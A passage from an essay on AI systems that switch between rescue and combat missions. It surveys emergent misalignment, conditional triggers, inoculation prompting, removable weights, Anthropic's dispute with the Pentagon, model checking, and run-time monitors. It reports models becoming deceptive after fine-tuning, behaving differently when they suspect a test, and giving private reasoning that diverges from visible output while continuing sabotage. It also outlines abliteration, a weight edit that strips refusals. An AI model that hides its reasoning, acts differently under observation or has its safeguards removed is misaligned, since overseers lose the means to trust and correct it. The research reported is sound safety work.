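American planes broadcast radio warnings telling people how to distinguish the cylindrical bomb from the rectangular food bag. The Pentagon also decided to recolor the packets. The Los Angeles Times article *Food Aid Packets in Search of a Color* reported that the Pentagon announced on November 1 that they would be blue, then dropped that choice over unspecified "cultural connotations." More than a week after the announcement, the packets were still yellow and officials had not picked another color.

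There was a real risk of people mistaking bomblets for air-dropped meals, but there is no confirmed case of this hurting anyone. Human Rights Watch's *Aftereffects*, based on a 2002 visit to Afghanistan, reports at least 127 casualties from unexploded bomblets but none who had mistaken one for food. The Pentagon had no reports of such injuries either. One deminer had heard that some children took the soda-can-shaped bomblets for drinks to go with the meals. The Pentagon also said it had not dropped bomblets and meals in the same areas. If so, the danger would have been lower, though people travel and bomblets remain in the ground for years.

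Noninterference would not detect this problem. Goguen and Meseguer note that users can presumably learn things outside the system, but their model excludes this. A boat could pass every test for leakage, and swimmers could still react to what they had seen an identical boat do the day before. They might swim away from a rescue boat because they had seen one explode, or toward a boat carrying a warhead because one had once saved them. The ICRC similarly notes that drones that armies adapt from commercial models may look just like the ones aid workers fly, which can create mistrust and endanger humanitarian work.

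Lights, a recorded message or a distinctive color could tell survivors that a boat has come to help. Like a red cross, the signal must be turned off or removed before the boat returns to combat. A new signal would not protect people who had already learned to trust the shape of the hull, just as changing the color of the food did not remove the yellow bomblets already on the ground.

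## Trained models that serve both missions

Behavior that a model learns in training is harder to remove than a target list or a detector threshold. A language model uses the same weights for rescue and combat, so training it for one also changes weights that the other depends on.

A mission order written as a table is much easier to divide, since editing a combat row leaves the rescue rows as they were. In a model, the side effect depends on how the two jobs overlap. Let θ be the model's weights, L_R(θ) its error on rescue tasks and L_C(θ) its error on combat tasks. A small step of combat training changes θ to θ − η∇L_C(θ), where η is the size of the step and the gradient ∇L_C points in the direction in which the combat error grows fastest. To a first approximation, the rescue error changes by

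−η ∇L_R(θ) · ∇L_C(θ).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, combat training also reduces the rescue error, as it might for map reading. The rescue error stays the same if the gradients are at right angles and rises if they point in opposite directions. Engineers can measure this effect, but only for the errors they thought to include in L_R. The most surprising side effects have appeared in behavior unrelated to the training task.

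### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialized dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterward the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

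The often-quoted figure of 20 percent of answers comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests. In the second dataset, the stated purpose apparently prevented it, since the code had not changed.

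Training on subjects other than code can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced it with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other topics. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a question about making money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery. Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer instead of examples to copy, also produced the effect when wrong answers scored higher.

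To find a cause, the researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In their view, a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and making a bad character more prominent is an easy way to make bad code more likely, but it also brings out the character's other habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features in four other models to web documents about villains, domination and harmful acts.

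#### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, the researchers could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90 percent of that skill.

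Other results suggest that the effect is sensitive to details researchers did not intend to test. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that very few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models, but that this was largely an artifact of the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

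Models with almost the same overall rate can also differ widely in which behaviors have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by separately measuring eight behaviors, including deception, dangerous content and discrimination, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. A rescue team would want separate figures for flattery, which is a nuisance, and for invented facts about a casualty, which could kill someone.

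### Misbehavior that needs a trigger

Testers can miss emergent misalignment if it appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the misalignment rate for GPT-4o trained on insecure code rises from 20 percent to 65 percent when the question resembles a coding task.

They then tried to remove the misalignment by mixing in good data. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. When the researchers asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent, and it was still 22 percent with only 20 percent insecure code.

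In another of their datasets, 20 percent of the recipes were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and had no fish. The model trained on them gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to say "fishing trip" instead, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

Retraining the insecure-code model on 10,000 examples of good chat behavior worked better. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from ordinary tests, and their rate fell to 0.41 percent on tests with coding cues.

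A model used for both rescue and combat would encounter such cues constantly, because the two missions share map coordinates, call signs and report formats. If combat training had left a conditional behavior of this kind, a test in everyday civilian language might not reveal it, and a real rescue request in military format might trigger it.

### Would this happen with rescue and combat?

None of these experiments trained a model for combat and then tested it on rescue, so several things would have to be true for the results to carry over to such a model. Schreiber and Goldstein mention a defense ministry that makes a model refuse less and accidentally makes it deceptive, but only as a possible danger.

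First, combat training would have to resemble misconduct. The classroom version of the insecure code suggests that training on lawful orders that include their reasons may do little harm. A bare list of strike recommendations, or one with some unlawful attacks mixed in by mistake, would be closer to the original dataset. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom version still gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question mentioned a class.

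The model would also have to be susceptible. The open models that consistently showed the effect after training on insecure code would be too large for most drones. But a small onboard model is not clearly safe, because Wang and colleagues cite experiments with other data in which models of 14 billion parameters reached 40 percent.

Finally, misaligned answers would have to lead to misaligned actions. Most of these experiments scored written replies to questions, while a mission planner chooses routes and calls other software. The explanation based on characters does not apply to a detector that only marks people in images, because the detector has not learned any characters. Combat training could still make it worse at finding swimmers, but that would be an ordinary loss of accuracy.

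The experiments are a good reason to include combat cues in the rescue tests of a language model trained for both missions, but they do not show how often such a model would fail.

### Language models adapted for military users

The company EdgeRunner AI has built a model that serves something like two missions. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a version of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, that the company fine-tuned on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The company tested it on questions for combat troops and for combat medics. The model matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on both sets, except on the medic questions at the high reasoning setting. These scores show that one set of weights can hold both kinds of knowledge. To learn whether the combat records changed the medical answers, the company would have to compare the model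 with one trained without those records.

#### Refusals

General-purpose models often refuse military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7 percent, the most of any public model, while GPT-5 Nano answered only 1.5 percent. The veterans chose questions that a model might flag as unsafe, so refusals are probably rarer in everyday use. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that armies need specialized models.

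Their own military-tuned model, EdgeRunner 20B, did no better at first, refusing 96.7 percent of the questions compared with 97.0 percent for the original gpt-oss-20b. Training on 1.6 million military records had added a lot to its knowledge of military subjects but had hardly changed how often it refused to discuss them.

The team then edited the weights directly, using a method called abliteration. They ran the model on harmful and harmless requests and subtracted the average internal activity for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. The difference gives a direction associated with refusal. If r̂ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and W is a weight matrix that writes to the model's internal state, the basic edit is

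W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW.

For any input x, W′x has no component in the direction r̂, so the matrix can no longer contribute to the refusal signal. The company used a version that varies the edit's strength by layer. The share of questions answered rose from 3.0 to 69.5 percent, while performance on other military tasks fell by 2 percent on average.

The edit weakens refusals as much during a rescue as in combat, and it separates requests by whether they are harmful, not by whether they are lawful. A benchmark of legitimate questions cannot show whether the edited model still refuses to plan an attack on a hospital. FitzGerald and colleagues want further training to bring refusals to zero, but an army that wants a model to reject plainly unlawful orders should not aim for zero refusals on every type of request.

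#### Tests of the law of war

Researchers have given GPT-4o three kinds of test on the law of war, with conflicting results. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions they wrote from American military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics. GPT-4o tied for the best score, 95.4 percent, and the worst model scored 81 percent. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes another set of experiments, in which eight models received 322 requests that openly called for violations of IHL. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the requests, and GPT-4o refused more than 98 percent.

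But *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) also used GPT-4o and two other models as decision-makers in 90 simulated crises. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent.

Recognizing the right answer among three options is easier than applying the rule when no one has pointed out that it matters. An openly unlawful request makes the problem easy to see, whereas in a simulation the model has to identify a proposed target as civilian without a cue. The simulations are therefore the most useful of the three tests for judging a planning system, although invented crises may differ from real ones in ways that affect the rates.

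Smaller models are a particular worry because they can fit on a drone and keep working without a radio link. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Some small models for portable devices broke the law in nearly 70 percent of cases. Compressing the models' weights to four bits each, a common way to save memory, also sharply reduced performance. Violations fell when models wrote out their reasoning before deciding. A navy should therefore test the compressed model that will go on the boat, not the full-sized original.

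None of these tests switched a model between rescue and combat. A test of switching would give the model the same facts, such as ten people in the water beside an enemy boat, in both modes and compare its answers.

### Ways to keep the behaviors apart

#### Instructions at run time

The easiest method is to tell the model which mission it is on. Operators can do this in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before any request, and they can change the prompt in seconds without retraining the model.

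An explicit prohibition reduced unauthorized access to zero in Anthropic's replays of one of its 2026 security incidents, but explaining the mission can also backfire. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that four small models refused harmless requests more often when users first claimed some official authority. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. The paper suggests that military users probably face the same problem, which could mean that a truthful statement such as "this is a naval rescue" makes a model less willing to help.

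An instruction also depends on the model's interpretation. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out that even if a developer writes an explicit rule on when a military AI agent must consult a person, the language model still has to interpret it in each case. Separate software that blocks the firing command does not have this weakness.

#### Training that ties a behavior to a context

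Inoculation prompting uses instructions during training instead. To stop training on insecure code from making a model broadly malicious, developers add a line such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. Because the line accounts for the bad code, training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general. Developers leave the line out when people use the model.

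Schreiber and Goldstein reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 percent to about 3 percent. Anthropic reported a 75 to 90 percent reduction in its own reinforcement learning and has begun using the method to train Claude.

A developer could try the same method with missions by adding "You are supporting an authorized combat mission" to every combat example. The model should then not show the combat behavior in rescues, where that line is absent. But it can still produce the behavior, and other text can trigger it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, found that the instruction "You write insecure code" restored some of the misalignment.

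Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that can make it take on the persona of Adolf Hitler, using the inoculation line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave Hitler as their name, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 percent of the time. With the inoculation line present, the rate was close to 100 percent. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. A different inoculation line left far fewer triggers, so developers cannot assume in advance whether a given line will leave many or few.

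If missions worked the same way, an operator who wrote "this is not a combat mission" might activate the combat behavior. Using different words in the prompts for each mission would be sensible but might not be enough. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity in the model's internal activity, which operators cannot see, predicted which prompts restore a behavior better than similar wording did. The evidence is a correlation in one family of models, Qwen2.5, and covers only two behaviors.

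How well inoculation works depends on several details of the training. Under the original inoculation line, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time after training on another model's responses and 11.6 percent after training on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. The line also has to be strong enough to produce the behavior before training, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many lines fail at this, perhaps because the untrained model refuses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites experiments in which inoculation made two of six models more willing to produce the unwanted behavior when asked.

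#### Removable parts of a network

Another approach is to make the model learn combat material in a part that engineers can remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general method, which controls which weights each training example can change.

A later version, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), sets aside some weights, θ_forget, for dangerous knowledge and leaves the rest, θ_retain, for everything else. It was designed for removing hazardous capabilities, but in a two-mission model it might work as follows:

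1. Engineers label each training example as combat or general.
2. When the model trains on a combat example, they block any change to θ_retain, so only θ_forget can learn from it.
3. When it trains on a general example, they set θ_forget to zero, so that the model learns to work without it.
4. Before a rescue, they set θ_forget to zero permanently in the rescue copy.

The original method blocked signals inside the network instead of blocking changes to the weights. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, this disrupted the rest of the training more and let more of the restricted information into the general weights.

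*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, or experts. Training on hazardous examples can update only the router and a designated group of experts, H. On general examples, the method sets the router's score for every expert in H to −∞, so the router never selects them. The model's original experts may already contain hazardous knowledge, and the method relies on that knowledge fading as they train without H. Attention layers and other shared parts stay frozen throughout training, so they keep whatever they had already learned.

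Labeling the training data is probably the biggest obstacle to serving both missions. A manual on land mines is combat material, but rescuers need it to avoid being killed. If engineers label it as combat, they remove it from the rescue model, and if they label it as general, the rescue model keeps some combat knowledge. Confining target selection to the combat model would make more sense than confining everything about weapons, but a habit of choosing targets may be harder to recognize in training data than a fact about mines.

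#### Separate models and adapters

Two models trained separately do not share weights, so combat training cannot change the rescue model. The main drawbacks are the extra memory and testing. A model with 20 billion parameters at four bits each takes up 10 gigabytes, so two take up 20. A large boat can carry both, but a small drone may have to load only one before it leaves.

A low-rank adapter is a compromise that requires training far fewer weights. Developers freeze a weight matrix W and train two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 32, B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, less than 2 percent of the 16.8 million in W. Removing the combat adapter restores the rescue model's original weights exactly, whereas retraining can leave a hidden trigger behind.

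Separation can still fail in other ways. Someone might load the wrong adapter, which is a mode error, and both missions inherit any fault in the shared W. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite evidence that misalignment can pass from one model to another when the second trains on text the first has written. A navy that used its combat model to write practice dialogues for the rescue model could therefore pass on any misalignment without noticing, even if the two models had separate weights.

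| Method | Cost | Evidence so far | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at run time | Almost none | Mixed: an explicit ban can work, while claims of authority can increase refusals | The model misreads or stops following them |
| Inoculation prompting | A change to the training data | Large reductions in ordinary tests | Other text brings the behavior back |
| Removable weights or experts | Special training and careful labels | Developed for hazardous knowledge, not missions | Combat knowledge remains in the shared parts |
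| Adapter for each mission | A little memory, and tests of each combination | Removal restores the original weights exactly | Wrong adapter loaded, or a fault in the shared model |
| Separate models | Double the memory and testing | No shared weights | One model learns from the other's output |

For a machine that can use force, separate adapters or models for each mission look like the best choice, because an inspector can check which file is loaded but cannot test every sentence that might trigger a hidden behavior. Instructions are still useful for details within a mission, such as the search area.

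### Limits set by the developer

Armed forces rarely build general-purpose models themselves, so the developer's contract may restrict how they use a model. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its public policies in January 2024 but kept its ban on developing weapons. Anthropic also loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

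Those prohibitions led to a public break between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

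Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation before her was retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her order blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

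On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), published the next day, found no response from the government or the court.

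#### Should vendors or commanders decide?

One argument for letting vendors bar some uses is that they know where their products are unreliable. A use can be lawful in principle and still be a bad idea for a model that picks civilian targets in simulations. What "any lawful use" covers also depends on who interprets the law. The government defended its strikes on suspected drug boats with a secret legal memo that many experts consider wrong. In practice, a vendor that agrees to "any lawful use" accepts the government's interpretation. Companies are also normally free to decline a sale.

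The argument for lawful command is that elected leaders and their officers, unlike a company's executives, answer for the use of force. The appeals court's majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way, and a commander cannot plan around a limit whose meaning is disputed mid-operation.

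The vendor's case is most convincing for limits based on measured reliability, since the company can show its evidence and lift the limit when the model improves. Its case is weaker for limits based on judgments about which wars are just. The parties should settle both kinds of limits before anyone depends on the model, because a commander who knows what the model won't do can bring another tool, while an unexpected refusal during a rescue could lead to a death.

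Anthropic's contract terms would not have separated rescue from combat, because they restricted a way of using force that a system could use on either mission. They would seem to permit a strike that a person approves, but they might forbid a rescue robot from defending its passenger with a gun that fires by itself.

#### Can a contract work if the developer cannot see the mission?

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can examine requests, although on a classified network few of its people may have permission to do so. EdgeRunner AI designed its 20-billion-parameter model to run on devices with no network connection, so OpenAI, which released the original weights, would learn nothing about a soldier's use of it. A customer who holds the weights can also remove most of the refusals the developer trained into them, as abliteration shows.

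Seeing the requests would not always reveal the mission, since a request to mark every person in an image looks the same on humanitarian and combat missions. A contract that limits use to rescue therefore relies on the customer's honesty unless something else enforces it.

The developer could deliver only a rescue adapter, though a capable customer could train another. The contract could also require the customer to record the mission, the loaded model and the commander's authorization each time the system runs. An inspector with a security clearance could compare those records with the mission orders and tell the developer only whether the customer had kept the terms. This would make a forbidden mission harder to hide, but would not prevent it. It would also require the military to accept an outside check on how it uses the model.

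## Testing and legal review of a system that can be reconfigured

A record of which model and mission order a machine had loaded is useful only if someone has tested that combination. Suppliers and commanders may describe a machine as safe in both modes, but this could mean any of the following:

- Each mode obeys its own rules.
- Every change from one mode to another is safe.
- The rules are the right ones.

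Trials, simulations and mathematical proofs can help show that a system follows its rules in a given mode. They can also help show that it follows them when it changes modes, but only if engineers run the modes one after another. None of these methods can show that the rules are right, because testers need a rule to decide whether the system passed. Lawyers, commanders and experienced rescuers have to judge whether the rules are right, though realistic exercises can help them by producing situations nobody wrote a rule for.

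### An invented example: both modes pass and the sequence fails

An uncrewed boat guards a convoy and sometimes picks up survivors. Its sensors follow contacts, which can be anything from a ship to a swimmer, and its software maintains a track for each one.

In rescue mode, the weapon is locked. The boat may come within 10 meters of people in the water, and it labels each of them "survivor".

In combat mode, the system may fire at an unknown contact that comes within 200 meters and ignores a warning, because explosive boats have attacked the convoy before. It may never fire at a contact labeled "protected".

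Testers try each mode separately, and both pass. The rescue trials go well, and the boat cannot shoot anyone because its weapon is locked. The combat trials all begin on open water, where the boat detects each contact about a kilometer away and has time to identify it. These trials include swimmers, and the boat always labels them "protected" long before they are within 200 meters.

Some weeks later, the boat is waiting beside four swimmers when the convoy comes under attack. The commander orders combat mode, with every required approval. The combat software has no "survivor" label, so it imports the four tracks as "unknown" contacts 10 meters away. It broadcasts a warning, and when the swimmers do not answer, it fires.

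Neither mode broke its rules. The operator also knew which mode was on, so this was not a mode error. The fault was in an assumption behind the combat trials, which always started with no unidentified contact nearby. Let S be the set of starting situations from which combat mode has been shown to be safe, E the set of situations in which rescue mode can end, and τ(e) the situation that the combat software starts with after a switch from e. The transition is safe if

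τ(e) ∈ S for every e in E.

Here, E includes situations with swimmers beside the boat, and τ turns them into unknown contacts, which S does not include.

Deleting the tracks during the switch would not help, because the boat would detect the swimmers again at 10 meters, with no time to identify them. The missing condition would keep the weapon locked until every person tracked during the rescue is labeled "protected" in the combat software and no unidentified contact is within 200 meters. If the boat cannot meet this condition, it would move away from the swimmers or wait for a person to identify the contacts. The drawback is that the convoy may lose a guard for several minutes during an attack.

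A lawyer would probably also object to the combat rule itself. Silence is weak evidence that a contact is hostile, and the law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The combat trials could not have exposed this problem, because the testers scored the boat on how well it followed that rule.

### Counting the cases

A system with two modes, rescue and combat, has two possible transitions, one in each direction. With four modes, such as rescue, combat, patrol and cargo, there are 12, because the system can switch from each mode to any of the other three.

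Conditions carried over from one mode can also affect how the system behaves in the next. Suppose there are 12 possible switches between modes and ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether survivors are aboard, whether the radio works, and whether a target list is still in memory. The conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which makes 12 × 1,024 = 12,288 cases.

Testing 12,288 cases at sea, at one hour each, would take 512 days without a break. A computer can work through them in moments if engineers can describe them precisely. With 20 conditions there are more than 12 million cases, and each still covers only one change of mode. A fault might appear only after two changes, for example if a permission granted for a patrol stays active through a cargo trip and into a rescue.

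### Model checking

Model checking searches all of these cases automatically. Engineers describe the system as a set of states and the steps between them, then write down a property that should always hold. The software explores every state the system can reach. If it finds one that breaks the property, it prints the steps that led there.

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School checked every path through a mission order, a simpler method related to model checking. Model checkers can also handle loops and several components running at once, such as a boat, its operator and a radio link that may fail at any moment.

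Four yes-or-no facts are enough to model the convoy boat: whether it is in combat mode, whether the weapon is live, whether a person is within 200 meters, and whether the software lists that person as unknown. The property is

G ¬(combat ∧ live ∧ near ∧ unknown),

where G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". There are only 16 states. If the engineers model combat mode alone, starting on open water, the checker never reaches the forbidden state, because the boat identifies people before they are near. If they add rescue mode and the switch, it finds a path immediately: start a rescue, approach a swimmer, change to combat. Adding the missing condition to the switch removes the path.

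The number of states doubles with every yes-or-no fact, so 40 facts give about a trillion combinations. Modern tools can often handle this many by grouping similar states, but engineers still have to leave out most of the physical world. They might reduce the sea to "calm" or "rough" and a detector to "detects the person" or "does not". The result applies to the simplified model, and a real boat may behave differently.

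In 2011 Matt Webster, Michael Fisher and colleagues used a model checker to test a model of an uncrewed aircraft's control software against a small selection of Britain's Rules of the Air. They then checked a more advanced program that chose its actions according to its goals and its beliefs about its surroundings. This showed that a model checker can verify some fairly sophisticated decisions, but the checks did not test whether the program's beliefs were true. If a sensor missed another aircraft, the program could obey every rule and still cause a collision.

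Louise Dennis, Fisher and others later applied model checking to ethical choices, such as where a failing drone should come down. Their program ranked the available plans by which ethical principles each would violate, and the checker could confirm that the program always picked the least bad plan by that ranking. The proof did not cover whether hitting an empty road is really worse than hitting a field of animals, which is a judgment made by whoever wrote the ranking.

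### Run-time assurance

Some controllers are too complicated to verify before launch, so run-time assurance checks them as they operate. The complex controller, which may include a neural network, is normally in control. A much simpler monitor checks for danger and, if it detects any, hands control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

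The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the accident. Suppose a boat traveling at v meters per second takes one second to react and then slows by 2 meters per second every second. It needs

v + v²/4 meters

to stop. At 35 knots, or 18 meters per second, that is 99 meters. To stop 10 meters short of a swimmer, the monitor has to intervene at 109 meters. If haze prevents it from detecting swimmers more than 60 meters away, it can guarantee this distance only at speeds below about 24 knots. Engineers could therefore verify the monitor perfectly and still have no guarantee, unless the monitor also limits the boat's speed to suit its sensors.

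This method's best-known success is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of a crewed F-16 when the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, then rolls it upright and climbs. It has saved more than ten pilots since it entered service in 2014. The method suits this task unusually well because mountains do not move and the aircraft carries a map of them, whereas no such map exists for people in the water.

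Ankush Desai and colleagues tested the approach on drones with a programming system called SOTER. In more than 100 hours of simulated flight, safe backup controllers took over about 100 times, each time avoiding a likely failure. The drone still crashed more than 30 times. According to the researchers, the monitor had ordered the switch before each crash, but the computer did not run the backup soon enough. The mathematical guarantee depended on the backup running on time, and the researchers expected an operating system with guaranteed timing to fix the problem.

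For a machine with several modes, the monitor should enforce the rules common to all modes and the conditions for switching between them. In the invented example, it could keep the weapon locked whenever anyone tracked during a rescue is in range, however the combat software labels them. It should get the tracks from a separate record, because a monitor that relied on the combat software's list would get the same four unknown contacts.

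As with a lost radio link, stopping is not always the safest backup. A monitor can also intervene unnecessarily, for instance by misclassifying a survivor as an obstacle and interrupting the rescue. Testers should count these interventions, because crews tend to switch off a safety system that keeps interrupting their work.

### Why tests of learned parts prove less

Unlike a mission table, a detector trained on examples has too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all. It can also give different answers for two images that look identical to a person.

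Testers have to rely on samples. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. They need 3,000 trials without a failure to support a rate below one in 1,000, and 30,000 to support a rate below one in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the trials resemble the missions. Thirty thousand trials in calm, warm water show little about how the system will perform in a winter storm. An enemy also chooses conditions to defeat the system, for instance by covering a vehicle with a pattern that confuses the detector. And if the developer retrains the model, the old trials are evidence about a model that is no longer in use. Testers can rerun the same images on the new model, but a developer who keeps adjusting the model until it passes will eventually fit it to those images.

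Mathematical proofs about neural networks are possible in narrow cases. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) checked 45 small networks designed to help uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. They proved several properties and found an input for which one network violated a property it should have had. Each network had only about 300 neurons and received a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so it was possible to write down what the network should do. Nobody can write a comparable formula for which combinations of pixels show a swimmer, so nobody can prove that a network identifies swimmers correctly.

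### Models that suspect a test

Unlike detectors, language models may recognize when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better during tests will look safer than it is.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, before companies release their models. In the testing behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in such an evaluation.

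A model can think about being tested without acting any differently. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to try to separate awareness of a test from its effect on behavior. In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge model concluded that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little or nothing about how the choices changed. Awareness could have made the model more careful, or more reckless because it assumed nothing was real.

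A military model might refuse an attack on shipwrecked sailors in an exercise but approve one in combat. It might also mistake a real mission for an exercise and treat real people as part of the scenario, much as Claude models explained away evidence that they had entered real computer systems.

The goal is for a model to behave the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. Testers could measure this for a rescue model by giving it the same facts twice, once with obvious signs of an exercise and once as a real mission log. The difference in its rate of violations estimates how much the belief that it is being tested affects its behavior. However, this estimate covers only signs that the testers know about, and the more realistic version may not fool the model.

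#### Watching the model during a mission

If tests before a mission are less reliable, monitoring during it becomes more important, but monitoring is getting harder too. Developers commonly use one language model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's post, tracked the properties that make this possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected.

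A model's reasoning may also differ from what it shows users. In an earlier evaluation, UK AISI gave models a history in which the models had already reasoned about sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match its visible output in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two other Claude models. The institute did not know why.

These findings come from general-purpose models in office and research settings, and nobody has published similar tests of a model that plans rescues or attacks. The findings still strengthen the case for run-time monitors that check physical facts, such as the distance to the nearest swimmer, instead of the model's reasoning.

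### Article 36 and changes after approval

Test results also inform legal review. Article 36 of Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances".

States conduct these reviews themselves and do not have to publish them, and no outside body checks them. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

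Reviewers consider how a state expects to use a weapon, but need not imagine every possible misuse. For a boat designed to alternate between rescue and combat, switching is part of the expected use. A review that covers only the combat mode is therefore incomplete, however thorough it is. Reviewers should also ask for evidence about transitions. Had they done so in the invented example, they would have found that nobody had any.

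A state may also have to repeat a review. The ICRC's guide to Article 36 covers existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function, as well as approved weapons that are later modified. Developers may update a weapon's software every week, and a full review of every update would delay urgent repairs, including repairs to the part that recognizes people who have surrendered. But if no single update is big enough to require a review, a weapon can change completely over several years without being reviewed again.

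The size of an update is a poor guide to whether it needs review. Changing one number, such as a detector's threshold, can change who gets attacked, while a complete redesign of the map display may change nothing important. It would make more sense to require a review whenever an update could affect what the machine attacks, whom it spares, or when it needs a person's approval.

### US Directive 3000.09

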